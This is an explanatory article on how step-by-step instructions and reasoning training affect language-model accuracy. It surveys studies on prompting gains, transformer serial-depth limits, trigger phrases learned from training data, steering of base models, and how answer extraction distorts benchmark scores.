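# Step-by-step instructions and measured accuracy in models not trained to reason

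## What is the difference between telling a model to reason and training it to reason?

A large language model is a program that continues text. In training, its developers adjust billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the program is good at predicting the next token in a passage. A token is a short word, a piece of a longer word, or a punctuation mark. The model writes its answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on the ones before it. The model can therefore use written working to compute its answer only if the working comes first.

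A chain of thought is the series of steps a model writes before its final answer. A user or evaluator can ask for one with a step-by-step instruction, such as "think step by step". The instruction does not change the model's weights, and its effect ends with the exchange. A developer can instead change the weights by training the model further to favour long reasoning, so that it reasons at length whether or not anyone asks.

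Chat models receive their input in labelled parts. The system prompt comes first and applies to the whole exchange, and it is usually written by whoever built the application or runs the test. The user message contains the question. *It's All Training* (2026), a paper on small language models, gives a typical example of a system prompt instruction: "Answer the multiple choice question by reasoning step by step", followed by a request for a single letter at the end. In some of the best-known experiments, researchers instead put the instruction at the start of the model's reply, so their results may not apply to system prompts.

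### Three kinds of model

A base model has learned only to predict text, and it has no particular tendency to follow instructions. Given a question, it may produce an answer, or another question if the text it learned from often runs that way. Olmo 3 is a convenient example because the Allen Institute for AI released every stage of its training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the base model was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, followed by two shorter phases on selected material.

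An instruction-tuned model is a base model that developers have trained further to follow requests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the classic method, applied to GPT-3. People write example answers, others compare the model's outputs, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of answers people preferred.

A reasoning-trained model has gone through another kind of training, usually reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes many attempts, the program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Developers can instead train a model to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger one, which is called distillation. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) lists distilled models as a separate group, but distillation also changes a model's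 weights so that it produces long reasoning. If the training started from an instruction-tuned model, that earlier model is called the backbone. Some recent models have a built-in reasoning mode, a setting that turns the trained reasoning on or off.

Whether a model counts as "not trained to reason" is a matter of degree. Ettinger and colleagues present Olmo 3 Instruct as a model that answers without thinking traces, the long passages of reasoning that its sibling Olmo 3 Think writes first. But according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), Instruct's training starts from a version of Think that had already learned from about 2.3 million synthetic reasoning traces, rather than from the base model. The developers then trained it on answers with the traces removed, and finished with reinforcement learning on checkable problems. At the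 7-billion-parameter size, the Think version it started from solved 69.6% of the problems on AIME 2024, a hard American mathematics competition. Instruct solved 6.7% after the training on answers without traces, and 44.3% after the later stages. In practice, "not trained to reason" means that nobody trained the model specifically to produce long reasoning, though it may have learned from some.

### One question under three prompts

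A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. How many does it have now? The replies below to this arithmetic problem are invented but typical in form.

| Text added to the question | Reply |
|---|---|
| None | Either "9 apples" or a few lines of working and then "9 apples", depending on the model |
| "Give only the final answer." | "9", or a wrong number |
| "Think step by step." | "The cafeteria starts with 23 apples. After lunch, 23 − 20 = 3 remain. With the new ones, 3 + 6 = 9. The answer is 9." |

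The short reply in the second row is a direct answer. The problem comes from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which uses it to illustrate the method. In that illustration, the model answers 27 when it has to give a number straight away and 9 when it writes the steps.

The gain from the instruction is a difference between two accuracies on the same questions, in percentage points:

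gain = accuracy with the step-by-step instruction − accuracy with a direct answer

Suppose a model gets 130 of 200 questions right (65%) when answering directly and 156 right (78%) with the step-by-step instruction. The gain is 13 percentage points, which is the same as 20% more correct answers. The instruction might have corrected 36 wrong answers and made 10 right answers wrong, for a net gain of 26. Even when the gain is near zero, the instruction may have changed many answers in both directions, and the gain can also be negative.

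The formula depends on the second term measuring answers given without reasoning. We can't safely assume this, because *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) found that many models write out their working even when the prompt forbids it.

### From worked examples to reinforcement learning

Wei and colleagues cite earlier work that trained models to reason using written solutions, either from scratch or starting from an existing model. They object that this training requires someone to produce a large set of good solutions. They instead wrote eight word problems with full solutions and put them in the prompt ahead of the new question, without changing the model's weights. The comparison prompt gave only the answers to its examples. With the full solutions, PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, more than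 doubled its accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, and set a new record.

Chain-of-thought prompting improved accuracy only in models of around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and scored lower than when they answered directly. Wei and colleagues also tested whether the steps themselves caused the improvement, by having the model write a row of dots instead of the steps or give its reasoning after the answer. Both variants scored about the same as direct answering.

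A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) tried prompting without examples in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. They began the model's reply with "Let's think step by step", let the model continue, and then fed the whole text back with a second phrase, such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", to get a final number. With text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. Eight worked examples still did better, at 93.0% and 48.7%, but the single sentence accounted for most of the improvement. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, however, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6%.

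Kojima and colleagues also tested sixteen versions of the sentence on MultiArith. Accuracy ranged from 45.7% ("The answer is after the proof.") to 78.7% with the nine that encouraged reasoning, and was at most 18.8% with the seven that were misleading or irrelevant. So the model was responding to the sentence's content and not merely to the presence of an extra sentence, although accuracy could still differ by twenty points between two sentences with much the same meaning.

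*Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) describes o1, a model trained through reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before replying. Its accuracy rose with more of this training and with more time to reason on each problem. On AIME 2024, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, while GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model, solved 12%. Because these are two different models, the 62-point gap does not isolate the effect of the reasoning training.

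The Chinese company DeepSeek published a more transparent case, *DeepSeek-R1*, in January 2025. The developers trained the paper's experimental model, R1-Zero, from a base model without giving it written solutions to imitate. The model made 16 attempts at each question. A program rewarded correct final answers and the required layout, and training reinforced the attempts that scored above the average for that question. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and responses grew longer during training, though the program did not reward length.

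Throughout that experiment, DeepSeek used the same prompt template, which described an assistant that thinks through the problem before answering. The starting score of 15.6% was therefore most likely that of a model already told to reason. If so, the 62-point gain came from the change in the weights. This is one model on one difficult exam, and it began as a base model. An instruction-tuned model, which is better at following the template, might well have started higher and gained less from training.

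### When models write the steps unasked

The distinction between telling and training has also become less clear because developers now put worked reasoning into the training data of models that they do not market as reasoning models. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) describes large-scale synthesis of chains of thought and mathematical proofs as a prevailing method in mid-training, a late phase of making the base model. Olmo 3's developers, for example, deliberately included instructions and thinking traces at that stage. Such data may also explain why instructions to reason work. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), Wang, Dravid and colleagues found that they could change which phrases elicit reasoning by editing the data.

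As a result, many instruction-tuned models now reason step by step without being asked. *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (2025) reports that recent small models often begin their answer to a plain question with a phrase like "Let's break this down into steps", and that adding the instruction then does little for their accuracy. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured the instruction's effect on GSM8K in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*. They gave three models the bare problem, and then the problem with "Let's think step by step" at the start of the reply. Accuracy rose from 67.3% to 81.4% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but only from 88.6% to 90.9% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 83.8% to 86.1% for Mathstral-7B, a model tuned for mathematics.

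The gap between those two or three points and the thirty that Kojima and colleagues measured on the same benchmark does not show that the instruction has become less effective, because the two studies used different baselines. Kojima and colleagues cut the model's direct reply short with the words "The answer is" or something similar. Pushkin and colleagues let the models write freely, so their starting figure already includes any reasoning the models produced without the instruction. The small differences for Qwen and Mathstral show how little the instruction adds to what these models do by default, but not how much the written steps themselves improve accuracy.

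### What a score measures

A model's measured accuracy depends on the prompt and on answer extraction, the rule that picks the final answer out of the model's output. Kojima and colleagues tested the same model twice on the same yes-or-no questions, from a set called StrategyQA, using different closing phrases. With one phrase, direct answers scored 12.7% and step-by-step answers 54.8%, a gain of 42.1 points. With the other, the scores were 54.3% and 52.3%, a loss of 2 points. The 12.7% score is far below the roughly 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that the first phrase mostly failed to draw out a readable yes or no, and that reasoning appeared to help largely because it repaired that failure.

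The problem also affects newer models. Pushkin and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct one worked example from GSM8K and searched its output for an answer in the dataset's format; it scored 3.0%. When they instead asked the model to restate its final answer as a number, it scored 86.9%. Mathstral scored at most 74.2% with the traditional human-written examples but reached 83.8% with none. Pushkin and colleagues attribute the loss to the model having to match someone else's style and format. They warn that such a weak prompt makes a model look less capable than it is and makes any rival method tested against it look better.

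Apart from lucky guesses and questions that leaked into the training data, a score is a lower bound on what a model can do, because another prompt may raise it. This complicates every comparison between a prompted model and a reasoning-trained one, since the two seldom receive the same prompt. In *It's All Training*, the models trained to think had no system prompt, and the evaluators started each reply with the marker that opens a reasoning trace, as in training. The instruction-tuned models received the step-by-step instruction for multiple-choice questions, but for open-ended ones their system prompt was "Answer the question concisely and accurately." Asking for a concise answer may well discourage written steps, so the difference in scores on open-ended questions reflects the prompts as well as the training.

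## Why can one sentence make an untrained model reason?

The instruction does not change the weights, so any ability it brings out must already have been in the model. It works partly because writing out steps allows a longer calculation than answering directly, and partly because the model has learned from its training data to associate certain phrases with worked solutions.

### A fixed amount of work per token

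Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks built as a stack of layers. To produce one token, the model passes the text so far through every layer once, in order. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token from the hidden states of the previous layer. A layer does many calculations at once, but a calculation that needs another's result usually has to wait for a later layer. After the last layer, the model must output a token.

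That token goes back in at the first layer. In a standard transformer this is the only way for a result from a late layer to reach an early one, as Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, explain. They calculated upper limits on the longest chain of simple operations, such as adding two numbers, that Google's Gemma 3 models can perform between one token and the next. For the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, the limit is 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T, where T is the length of the text in tokens. Doubling the text adds only 20 operations to a limit of more than 11,000. A longer problem therefore brings almost no extra sequential work per token, even if it has many more steps. (The operations are elementary arithmetic inside the network, so the limit does not mean that the model can do 11,000 steps of reasoning.)

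Suppose a model is asked to start with 17, multiply by 3, subtract 6, divide by 5 and add 4. The results are 51, 45, 9 and 13. To answer directly, the model has to do all four operations before it writes the first digit, with some layers finding 51 and later layers using it to find 45. If it writes "17 × 3 = 51" first, 51 becomes part of the text, and the model can use all its layers again for 51 − 6. Each line then needs only one operation, however long the calculation is.

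A model with L layers does L layers of sequential work to produce a one-token answer. If it writes T tokens first, the maximum rises to (T + 1) × L. A 28-layer model that writes 100 tokens of working can therefore do up to 2,828 layers of sequential work instead of 28. But each token passes on only the choice of one word or number, so the extra layers help only if the model writes down results it needs later.

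Some long calculations can be split into parts that are done at the same time. To add eight numbers, for example, one can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then one. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on four problems. One was parallel: addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock. Theorists believe the other three, which included squaring a number repeatedly, must be done in sequence. On these sequential problems, models that wrote out steps succeeded with a few layers, while models that didn't needed many layers or failed. Li and colleagues also proved that a transformer of fixed depth can compute anything a circuit of T logic gates can if it writes T steps.

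The number of steps has to grow fast enough as the problem gets larger. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that steps add little if their number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. If standard conjectures hold, a transformer with so few steps still cannot determine in general whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links.

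These proofs show that suitable weights exist, not that any particular model has them. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) instead prove a limit for every transformer, however it was trained. Replacing the chain of thought with text that does not depend on its content limits accuracy to the best that a fixed-depth computation could achieve on the task. When they erased the chains of open reasoning-trained models just before the final answer, accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points on AIME and MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. Shuffling the sentences did not reduce accuracy, but shuffling the tokens reduced it as much as erasing the whole chain. Since these models were trained to rely on their chains, the size of the fall does not show how much an instruction-tuned model needs written steps.

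Tokens without useful content can help a little. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* tested models on fairly easy competition problems. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 got 45% right when it had to answer immediately and 51% when a meaningless string of counting numbers came before the answer. In 2022, Wei and colleagues found no such benefit from rows of dots. Filler allows more parallel computation but doesn't carry intermediate results forward, so it cannot replace written steps on a long sequential problem.

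### Direct answers get worse as the steps add up

If this account is right, direct answers should become less accurate as problems need more steps, and the accuracy of step-by-step answers should fall much less. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, tested this on instruction-tuned models. In the direct condition, the model received a system prompt to give only the answer, and its output was capped at 32 tokens. In the step-by-step condition, it could write up to 2,048 tokens. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct on 800 GSM8K problems, grouped by the number of calculations in each problem's solution.

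| Calculations needed | Problems | Direct answer | With written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 54.2% | 97.9% |
| 2–3 | 444 | 53.8% | 94.8% |
| 4–6 | 294 | 18.0% | 91.5% |
| 7 or more | 14 | 7.1% | 92.9% |

The last row covers only 14 problems, but the fall from 53.8% to 18.0% is based on hundreds. Memorised answers do not explain the pattern, because when Kurtulush repeated the test with the names and numbers in the problems changed, this model's overall gain from written steps rose slightly, from 53.9 to 59.8 points.

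The experiment can't separate the benefit of recording intermediate results from the benefit of extra computation, because a transformer gets both by writing tokens. Problems with more steps may also be harder for other reasons, such as longer wording. The theorem that inspired the study applies to these models only for prompts so long that the number of tokens would have more than 10³⁴ digits. The figures fit the idea of a limit on sequential work, but no theorem predicts where between three and six steps a real model should start to fail.

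### Openings that lead to reasoning

The limit on sequential work explains why written steps help. It doesn't explain why a phrase should make a model write them. Wang and colleagues looked for the reason in the training data, working mostly with the base model Olmo-3-7B, whose data are public. They split each response to a prompt x into an opening c, usually its first one or two tokens, and a continuation y:

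p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) × p(y | x, c)

The first factor is the probability that the model begins with that opening, and the second is the probability of the rest, given that opening. A model with a low score may be bad at solving problems even after a good opening, or it may be able to solve them but rarely begin with one. To tell which explanation is right, Wang and colleagues supplied the opening and let the model continue.

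The researchers' main prompt ended without a full stop, so Olmo-3-7B often began its response by adding one. What followed the full stop mattered a great deal. The table covers 2,000 responses to MATH-500. Its last column covers further runs in which the researchers set the opening of the response for every problem.

| Opening | Share of responses | Accuracy when the model began this way itself | Accuracy when forced |
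|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop, blank line | 29% | 71.6% | 76.6% |
| Full stop, new line | 56% | 24.8% | 26.2% |
| Anything else | 15% | 45.6% | not applicable |

The model's overall accuracy is the average of the third column weighted by the second, or 0.29 × 71.6 + 0.56 × 24.8 + 0.15 × 45.6 ≈ 41.5%. The opening itself affects accuracy, not just the difficulty of the problems it appears on, since forcing the blank line on all 500 problems gave an even higher score than when the model produced it unprompted. After the blank line, the model nearly always wrote "Okay" and began to deliberate, whereas after a single new line it often wrote "Answer" and gave a short, usually wrong reply.

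To find good openings without an answer key, Wang and colleagues first listed the 20 that the model was most likely to produce. They then had it write 16 continuations from each opening for each of 30 training problems, and measured how far the final answers agreed using entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of the 16 responses that gave a particular answer. H is 0 if all 16 agree and 1 if they split evenly between two answers. They chose the opening with the lowest average entropy. Agreement was a good guide to correctness here, although a model can be consistently wrong. Of 500 openings that the researchers later scored against the true answers, the chosen one was within 1.1 points of the best.

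For Olmo-3-7B, the best opening was a full stop with a blank line, followed by "Okay". Starting responses with these two tokens raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version of the same model trained with reinforcement learning. On AIME 2024, which is much harder, the opening raised accuracy from 12.0% to 23.3%, closing about half the gap to the trained version's 35.2%.

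The base model scored its initial 42% with a prompt that already began "Solve the following math problem step by step", and the 36-point rise came on top of that instruction. The model could evidently solve many more problems than it did with the instruction alone.

The opening also made responses longer, from an average of 4,800 tokens to 6,700, so the improvement might have come from length alone. Wang and colleagues checked this by cutting off all responses at the same token limit and scoring what remained. The "Okay" responses were more accurate at every limit from 1,000 tokens up. With some other openings, the model wrote responses twice as long as the "Okay" responses but scored lower than it did with no fixed opening.

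Reinforcement learning seems to have worked largely by making the good opening more common. In the researchers' training runs, its probability rose from 0.14 to 0.65. They also had the base and trained models finish each other's responses. When the base model continued from the trained model's opening, it got 77.7% right, slightly more than the trained model got alone (75.1%). The trained model got only 43.7% right when it continued from the base model's opening.

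### Retraining with "chicken" and "duck duck goose"

"Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in Olmo's mid-training data, though the word has nothing to do with mathematics. To test whether the word's effect came from its association with these traces, Wang and colleagues repeated part of the mid-training from the same checkpoint. They used the same text in the same order but replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout.

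After training on the original text, responses forced to open with "Chicken" were correct on 2.4% of MATH-500 problems, and the model tended to invent problems about chicken nuggets. After training on the edited text, they were correct on 37.2%, about the same as responses opening with "Okay" in that model (38.3%). "Okay" kept its effect because the model had learned the association before mid-training. The effect disappeared when the researchers also replaced the label "Question:" with "Okay," in short question-and-answer documents. The model then usually followed an opening "Okay" with a new question, and accuracy fell to 0.2%.

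The scores are low because these runs used 10 billion tokens, a tenth of the normal amount. In a full run with 100 billion tokens, "Chicken" reached 76.9%, compared with 18.2% for the unedited model.

Another experiment tested an instruction in the prompt without forcing any opening. The researchers replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose", the name of a children's game, throughout the 10-billion-token text. They then compared two prompts that differed only in the phrase after "Think".

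| Accuracy on MATH-500 | "Think step by step" | "Think duck duck goose" |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on original text | 12.2% | 6.4% |
| Trained on edited text | 14.9% | 16.5% |

The nonsense instruction ended up at least as effective as the real one, so a phrase does not need to describe reasoning to elicit it. But the evidence is weaker than for "chicken", because the model still got more than four in five problems wrong with either instruction, and there was no full-length run. The edit also raised the score of the ordinary phrase by 2.7 points, so the 10-point rise for "duck duck goose" may not all come from the new association.

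This is consistent with Kojima and colleagues' finding that sentences encouraging reasoning work and irrelevant ones don't. In ordinary text, phrases that mean "show your working" appear next to working, while "duck duck goose" does not. A phrase's meaning is normally related to the text around it, and separating the two required editing the training data.

### Steering a base model through a solution

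An opening acts only at the start of a response, but Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, intervened throughout the response to find out what reasoning training adds to a base model. They first sorted sentences from a reasoning-trained model's working into 5 to 15 categories, according to the hidden states behind them. The categories were meant to capture kinds of reasoning step, such as checking an intermediate result. For each category they then trained a steering vector, a list of numbers that pushes the base model towards that kind of step when added to its hidden state.

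During the test, the base model wrote the solution while the reasoning-trained model ran alongside it. Where both predicted the same next token, the base model carried on undisturbed. Where they disagreed, the hidden state of the reasoning-trained model determined which category was needed, and the researchers added the matching vector to the base model. They measured success as the share of the accuracy gap that the steering closed:

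share closed = (steered − base) ÷ (reasoning-trained − base)

On GSM8K, the base Qwen2.5-32B model scored 69.5%, the steered model 95.5% and the reasoning-trained model 97.2%, so steering closed about 94% of the gap. On MATH-500, steering raised the base model's score from 61.1% to 81.8%, closing 60% of the gap to the reasoning-trained model's 95.8%. Across four models trained by reinforcement learning and three mathematics tests, steering closed an average of roughly 76% of the gap, with only about 5% to 12% of tokens steered. Random vectors of the same size made the base model worse, so the improvement did not come from the disturbance alone.

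Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use kinds of reasoning that the base model already has. That fits the results with openings, but to reach these scores the base model needed a reasoning-trained model to choose the next kind of step at every disagreement, which no sentence in a prompt can do. For distilled models, steering closed only 11% of the gap on average. Either those models had learned kinds of reasoning that their base models lacked, or the method failed to find the right vectors.

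### Changing one hidden state in an instruction-tuned model

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, tested a situation closer to that of a user writing a system prompt. They ran two instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on 25 tasks with prompts that differed only in the system instruction. One instruction described the model as "a step-by-step reasoner", and the other asked for the answer without steps. Average accuracy was 46% for direct answers and 69% with written steps for Llama, and 52% and 77% for Qwen.

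They then tried to reach the right answers from the direct prompt by changing a single hidden state. For each question, they recorded the hidden states for every token of the step-by-step response. They copied these one at a time into the direct run, just before the answer, and noted which ones led to a correct answer. They subtracted half the average of the unsuccessful states from the average of the successful ones to get a direction for that question. Before the model wrote anything, they turned the direct prompt's hidden state to point along this direction. Accuracy rose to 85% and 86%, higher than with full written steps.

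The researchers needed the correct answer to build the direction, because they used it to sort the successful states from the rest. The 85% and 86% are therefore upper bounds on what this kind of change could achieve, and a user without the answers could not obtain them. Some of the directions may have encoded the answer. On a yes-or-no question, for example, the states sorted as successful are those that made the model give the right one of two words. Turning the hidden state towards the average of the unsuccessful states cut accuracy to 9% and 16%, far below the direct prompt, as one would expect if the averages partly encoded particular answers.

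Without the answer key, the improvement disappeared. A direction averaged over all the questions in a task left accuracy at 46% and 50%, and an attempt to predict each question's direction from the direct prompt has not helped so far either. The models also still wrote out some working when they had to calculate. On a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, Llama got almost none right when answering directly. With the direction, it wrote an average of 55 tokens, compared with 140 under the step-by-step instruction. The study suggests that much of a normal chain of thought is unnecessary, but it does not show that a model can do long calculations without writing anything down.

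### From a forced opening to an instruction

Most of this evidence comes from base models solving mathematics problems, and most of the interventions are stronger than an instruction. A forced opening appears in every response, while an instruction only changes the prompt x. The instruction helps to the extent that it makes useful openings more likely or improves what follows them. Wang and colleagues ran an automatic search, guided by correct answers, for the best text to force at the start of Olmo-3-7B's replies. The search returned "Let's analyze the problem carefully." Even with that sentence forced into every reply, the model scored 67.0% on MATH-500, 11 points lower than with "Okay".

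An opening helps less in models that already reason when asked. The "Okay" opening raised Olmo-3-7B-Instruct's accuracy on MATH-500 by only 1.6 points, from 92.1% to 93.7%. It added 6 to 7 points in two Qwen3 models with their built-in reasoning mode turned off. The openings chosen for mathematics helped some base models on code and slightly hurt others.

Results for base models do not carry over directly to instruction-tuned models, and Llama-3.1-8B is the clearest example. Wang and colleagues found that none of the openings they tried made the base model reason well, and that every one lowered its score when the prompt included worked examples. But Pushkin and colleagues found that "Let's think step by step" raised the instruction-tuned version's accuracy on GSM8K by 14 points. The later training probably created or strengthened that model's link between the sentence and step-by-step working,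 but nobody has yet tested this by editing instruction-tuning data, as the "chicken" experiment did with mid-training data.

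## On which text tasks does the instruction raise accuracy, and by how much?

The instruction raises accuracy most on problems that need several steps of calculation or formal logic. On other text tasks the gain is usually a few points at most, and on some tasks accuracy falls.

Models from before 2025 already showed this pattern clearly. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, went through 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared step-by-step prompting with direct answers, giving 1,218 comparisons in total. Step-by-step prompting raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or finding the shortest path through a network), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, average accuracy was 56.8% with written steps and 56.1% without. Sprague and colleagues do not count that difference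 in the method's favour, because written steps take more computation, which could instead be used for something such as combining the answers to several prompts.

Published comparisons reflect what researchers chose to test, so Sprague and colleagues also ran 14 models on 20 datasets. Gains reached 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, the set of competition problems from which MATH-500 is drawn. Accuracy rose little or not at all on tests of commonsense, language understanding and reading comprehension. One exception was StrategyQA, whose questions require the model to combine several facts. Ten of the 14 models made statistically significant gains on it.

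Another apparent exception was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects from law to mathematics. Sprague and colleagues split its questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's response. Questions with one in either place accounted for as much as 95% of the gain, so the improvement came almost entirely from questions involving calculation. The equals sign is less useful for predicting when the instruction will help, because it may appear only in the response.

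### Planning a solution and carrying it out

Sprague and colleagues divide solving a problem into planning, which is working out what to do, and execution, which is carrying out that plan correctly. Written steps could help a model with either stage. In one GSM8K problem, Courtney says there were 48 people, which overstates the true number by 20%. The plan is to divide 48 by 1.2, and executing it gives 40.

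To separate the stages, the researchers had models write their plan as a short Python program, or as formal logic for logic puzzles. They then had the model answer straight after the plan, had it work through the plan step by step, or had ordinary software run the plan. They compared all three methods with plain direct and step-by-step answers.

For many models and datasets, having a plan accounted for only a minor part of the gain. Accuracy rose much more when the model also worked through the plan in writing, especially in mathematics. This fits the view that writing out steps lets a model do more sequential computation. But in most cases, software that executed the same plans was more accurate than the model working through them itself, even though a plan the software could not read counted as wrong, or as a guess on multiple-choice questions. A model that can run code therefore needs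 the instruction less on the problems where the instruction helps most.

### Recent measurements

The three instruction-tuned models Kurtulush tested in 2026 show the same division. The table gives the accuracy gain in percentage points on five benchmarks. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, and HumanEval consists of 164 exercises in writing short Python functions.

| Benchmark | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-32B |
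|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +68.0 | +59.9 | +53.9 |
| MATH | +67.5 | +58.6 | +55.4 |
| MMLU | +4.6 | +2.5 | +2.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.0 | +3.3 | +0.8 |
| HumanEval | −28.7 | +9.1 | +23.2 |

The gains of around 60 points in mathematics depend on a strict baseline, since Kurtulush cut direct answers off after 32 tokens on GSM8K and 64 on MATH. Qwen-2.5-7B scored about 91% on GSM8K with written steps, both in this study and in one by Pushkin and colleagues. But Pushkin and colleagues measured a gain of only 2.3 points, because they let the model write freely in the comparison condition.

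On ARC-Challenge, the models already scored between 82% and 95% when answering directly, which left little room for improvement. They may also have seen some of the questions in training. Qwen-2.5-7B's overall accuracy did not change because written steps corrected 39 wrong answers and replaced 39 right answers with wrong ones, across 800 questions.

An early draft of the study reported large losses on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, but these came from a mistake in answer extraction. The scoring program took the first standalone capital letter from A to D in the output as the answer, so when a model discussed the options in order before choosing one, the program recorded A. After Kurtulush corrected this, no loss remained on either benchmark.

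The HumanEval results are harder to interpret. With written steps, Qwen-2.5-7B fell from 74.4% to 45.7%, while Qwen-2.5-32B rose from 62.2% to 85.4%. The smaller model therefore scored 12 points higher than the larger one when answering directly, which is unlikely to reflect their real ability to program. The direct condition allowed 256 tokens, enough to write a function, so the comparison was between writing code at once and explaining it first. Kurtulush does not explain the smaller model's loss. A scoring fault had originally put the larger model's direct score at 15.9%, and the paper's breakdown by number of steps still averages to that old figure, so the breakdown is not evidence about where code generation fails.

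Mehrafarin and Konstas cover a wider range of tasks. When told to answer directly, the models wrote about one token, so the baseline contains almost no written reasoning. The next table gives their average results for each type of task, excluding two spatial tasks.

| Type of task | Number of tasks | Gain for Llama 3.1 8B | Gain for Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and counting | 3 | 60 | 62 |
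| Logic | 6 | 27 | 22 |
| Time and tracking changes | 6 | 26 | 38 |
| Cause, commonsense and knowledge | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Language | 4 | 7 | 8 |

Part of the difference between arithmetic and logic comes from the form of the answers. A model that cannot solve an arithmetic problem will rarely guess the right number, but it will get about half of a set of yes-or-no questions right by guessing. This limits the possible gain over guessing on yes-or-no questions to about 50 points. On Web of Lies, a puzzle about who is telling the truth, Llama gained about 40 points, rising from 51% to 92%.

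Problems that take more steps do not always gain more from the instruction. In puzzles about putting objects in order, Llama gained 23 points with three objects, 14 with five and 12 with seven. Its direct answers became less accurate as objects were added, but the accuracy of its step-by-step answers fell faster, from 74% to 42%. Writing out the steps lets the model do a longer calculation but also gives it more chances to make a mistake.

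Both models did worse on two tasks when they wrote out steps. In one, the model picks the film most like four others, and in the other, it picks the small change to a name that makes it funny. Llama's accuracy fell by 10 points on the first and 9 on the second, and Qwen's fell by 6 and 3. Mehrafarin and Konstas suggest that such questions have no intermediate results to write down, so the extra text may only lead the model away from a good first answer. They did not test this explanation separately.

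### When the average rises but reliability falls

*The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), a Wharton School report, tested each question 25 times under each prompt, whereas most of these studies test each question once. It used the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test in biology, physics and chemistry at doctoral level. One prompt told the model to answer without any explanation or thinking, another told it to think step by step, and a third added nothing to the question.

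Repeating the questions matters because average accuracy and reliability can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model answers four questions 25 times each, with these invented results:

| Question | Correct when answering directly | Correct with written steps |
|---|---|---|
| A | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| B | 25 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| C | 0 of 25 | 15 of 25 |
| D | 0 of 25 | 5 of 25 |
| Average accuracy | 50% | 68% |
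| Questions right every time | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

Written steps make the model much better on the hard questions C and D, which raises the average. They also cause two wrong answers on question B, so it no longer counts as right every time. Counting only questions that are right on all 25 attempts makes the measure very sensitive to rare errors. A model with a 98% chance of getting a question right on each independent attempt has only about a 60% chance of getting all 25 right (0.98²⁵).

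In the Wharton tests, the instruction raised average accuracy most for Gemini 2.0 Flash (13.5%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (11.7%) among the five models not trained to reason. The smallest gain, 4.4% for GPT-4o-mini, was not statistically significant. (It is unclear from the report's summary whether these are percentage points or relative changes.) But the share of questions answered correctly all 25 times rose only for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by 10.1%. It did not change significantly for GPT-4o and fell for the other three models, most of all for Gemini 1.5 Pro (17.2%).

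These gains are relative to a prompt that forbids reasoning. When Meincke and colleagues added no instruction, most of the models wrote some brief reasoning anyway, and asking those models to think step by step made little difference. Ariel and colleagues found that models may reason even when the prompt forbids it, so the true gains could be larger than the measured ones.

The instruction helped little in models already trained to reason. Average accuracy rose by 2.9% for OpenAI's o3-mini and 3.1% for its o4-mini, but fell by 3.3% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The share of questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash got right every time fell by 13.1%.

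The instruction also made responses slower. Models not trained to reason took 35% to 600% longer than when they answered directly, which added about 5 to 15 seconds. Reasoning-trained models took 20% to 80% longer, but this added 10 to 20 seconds because they were slower to begin with.

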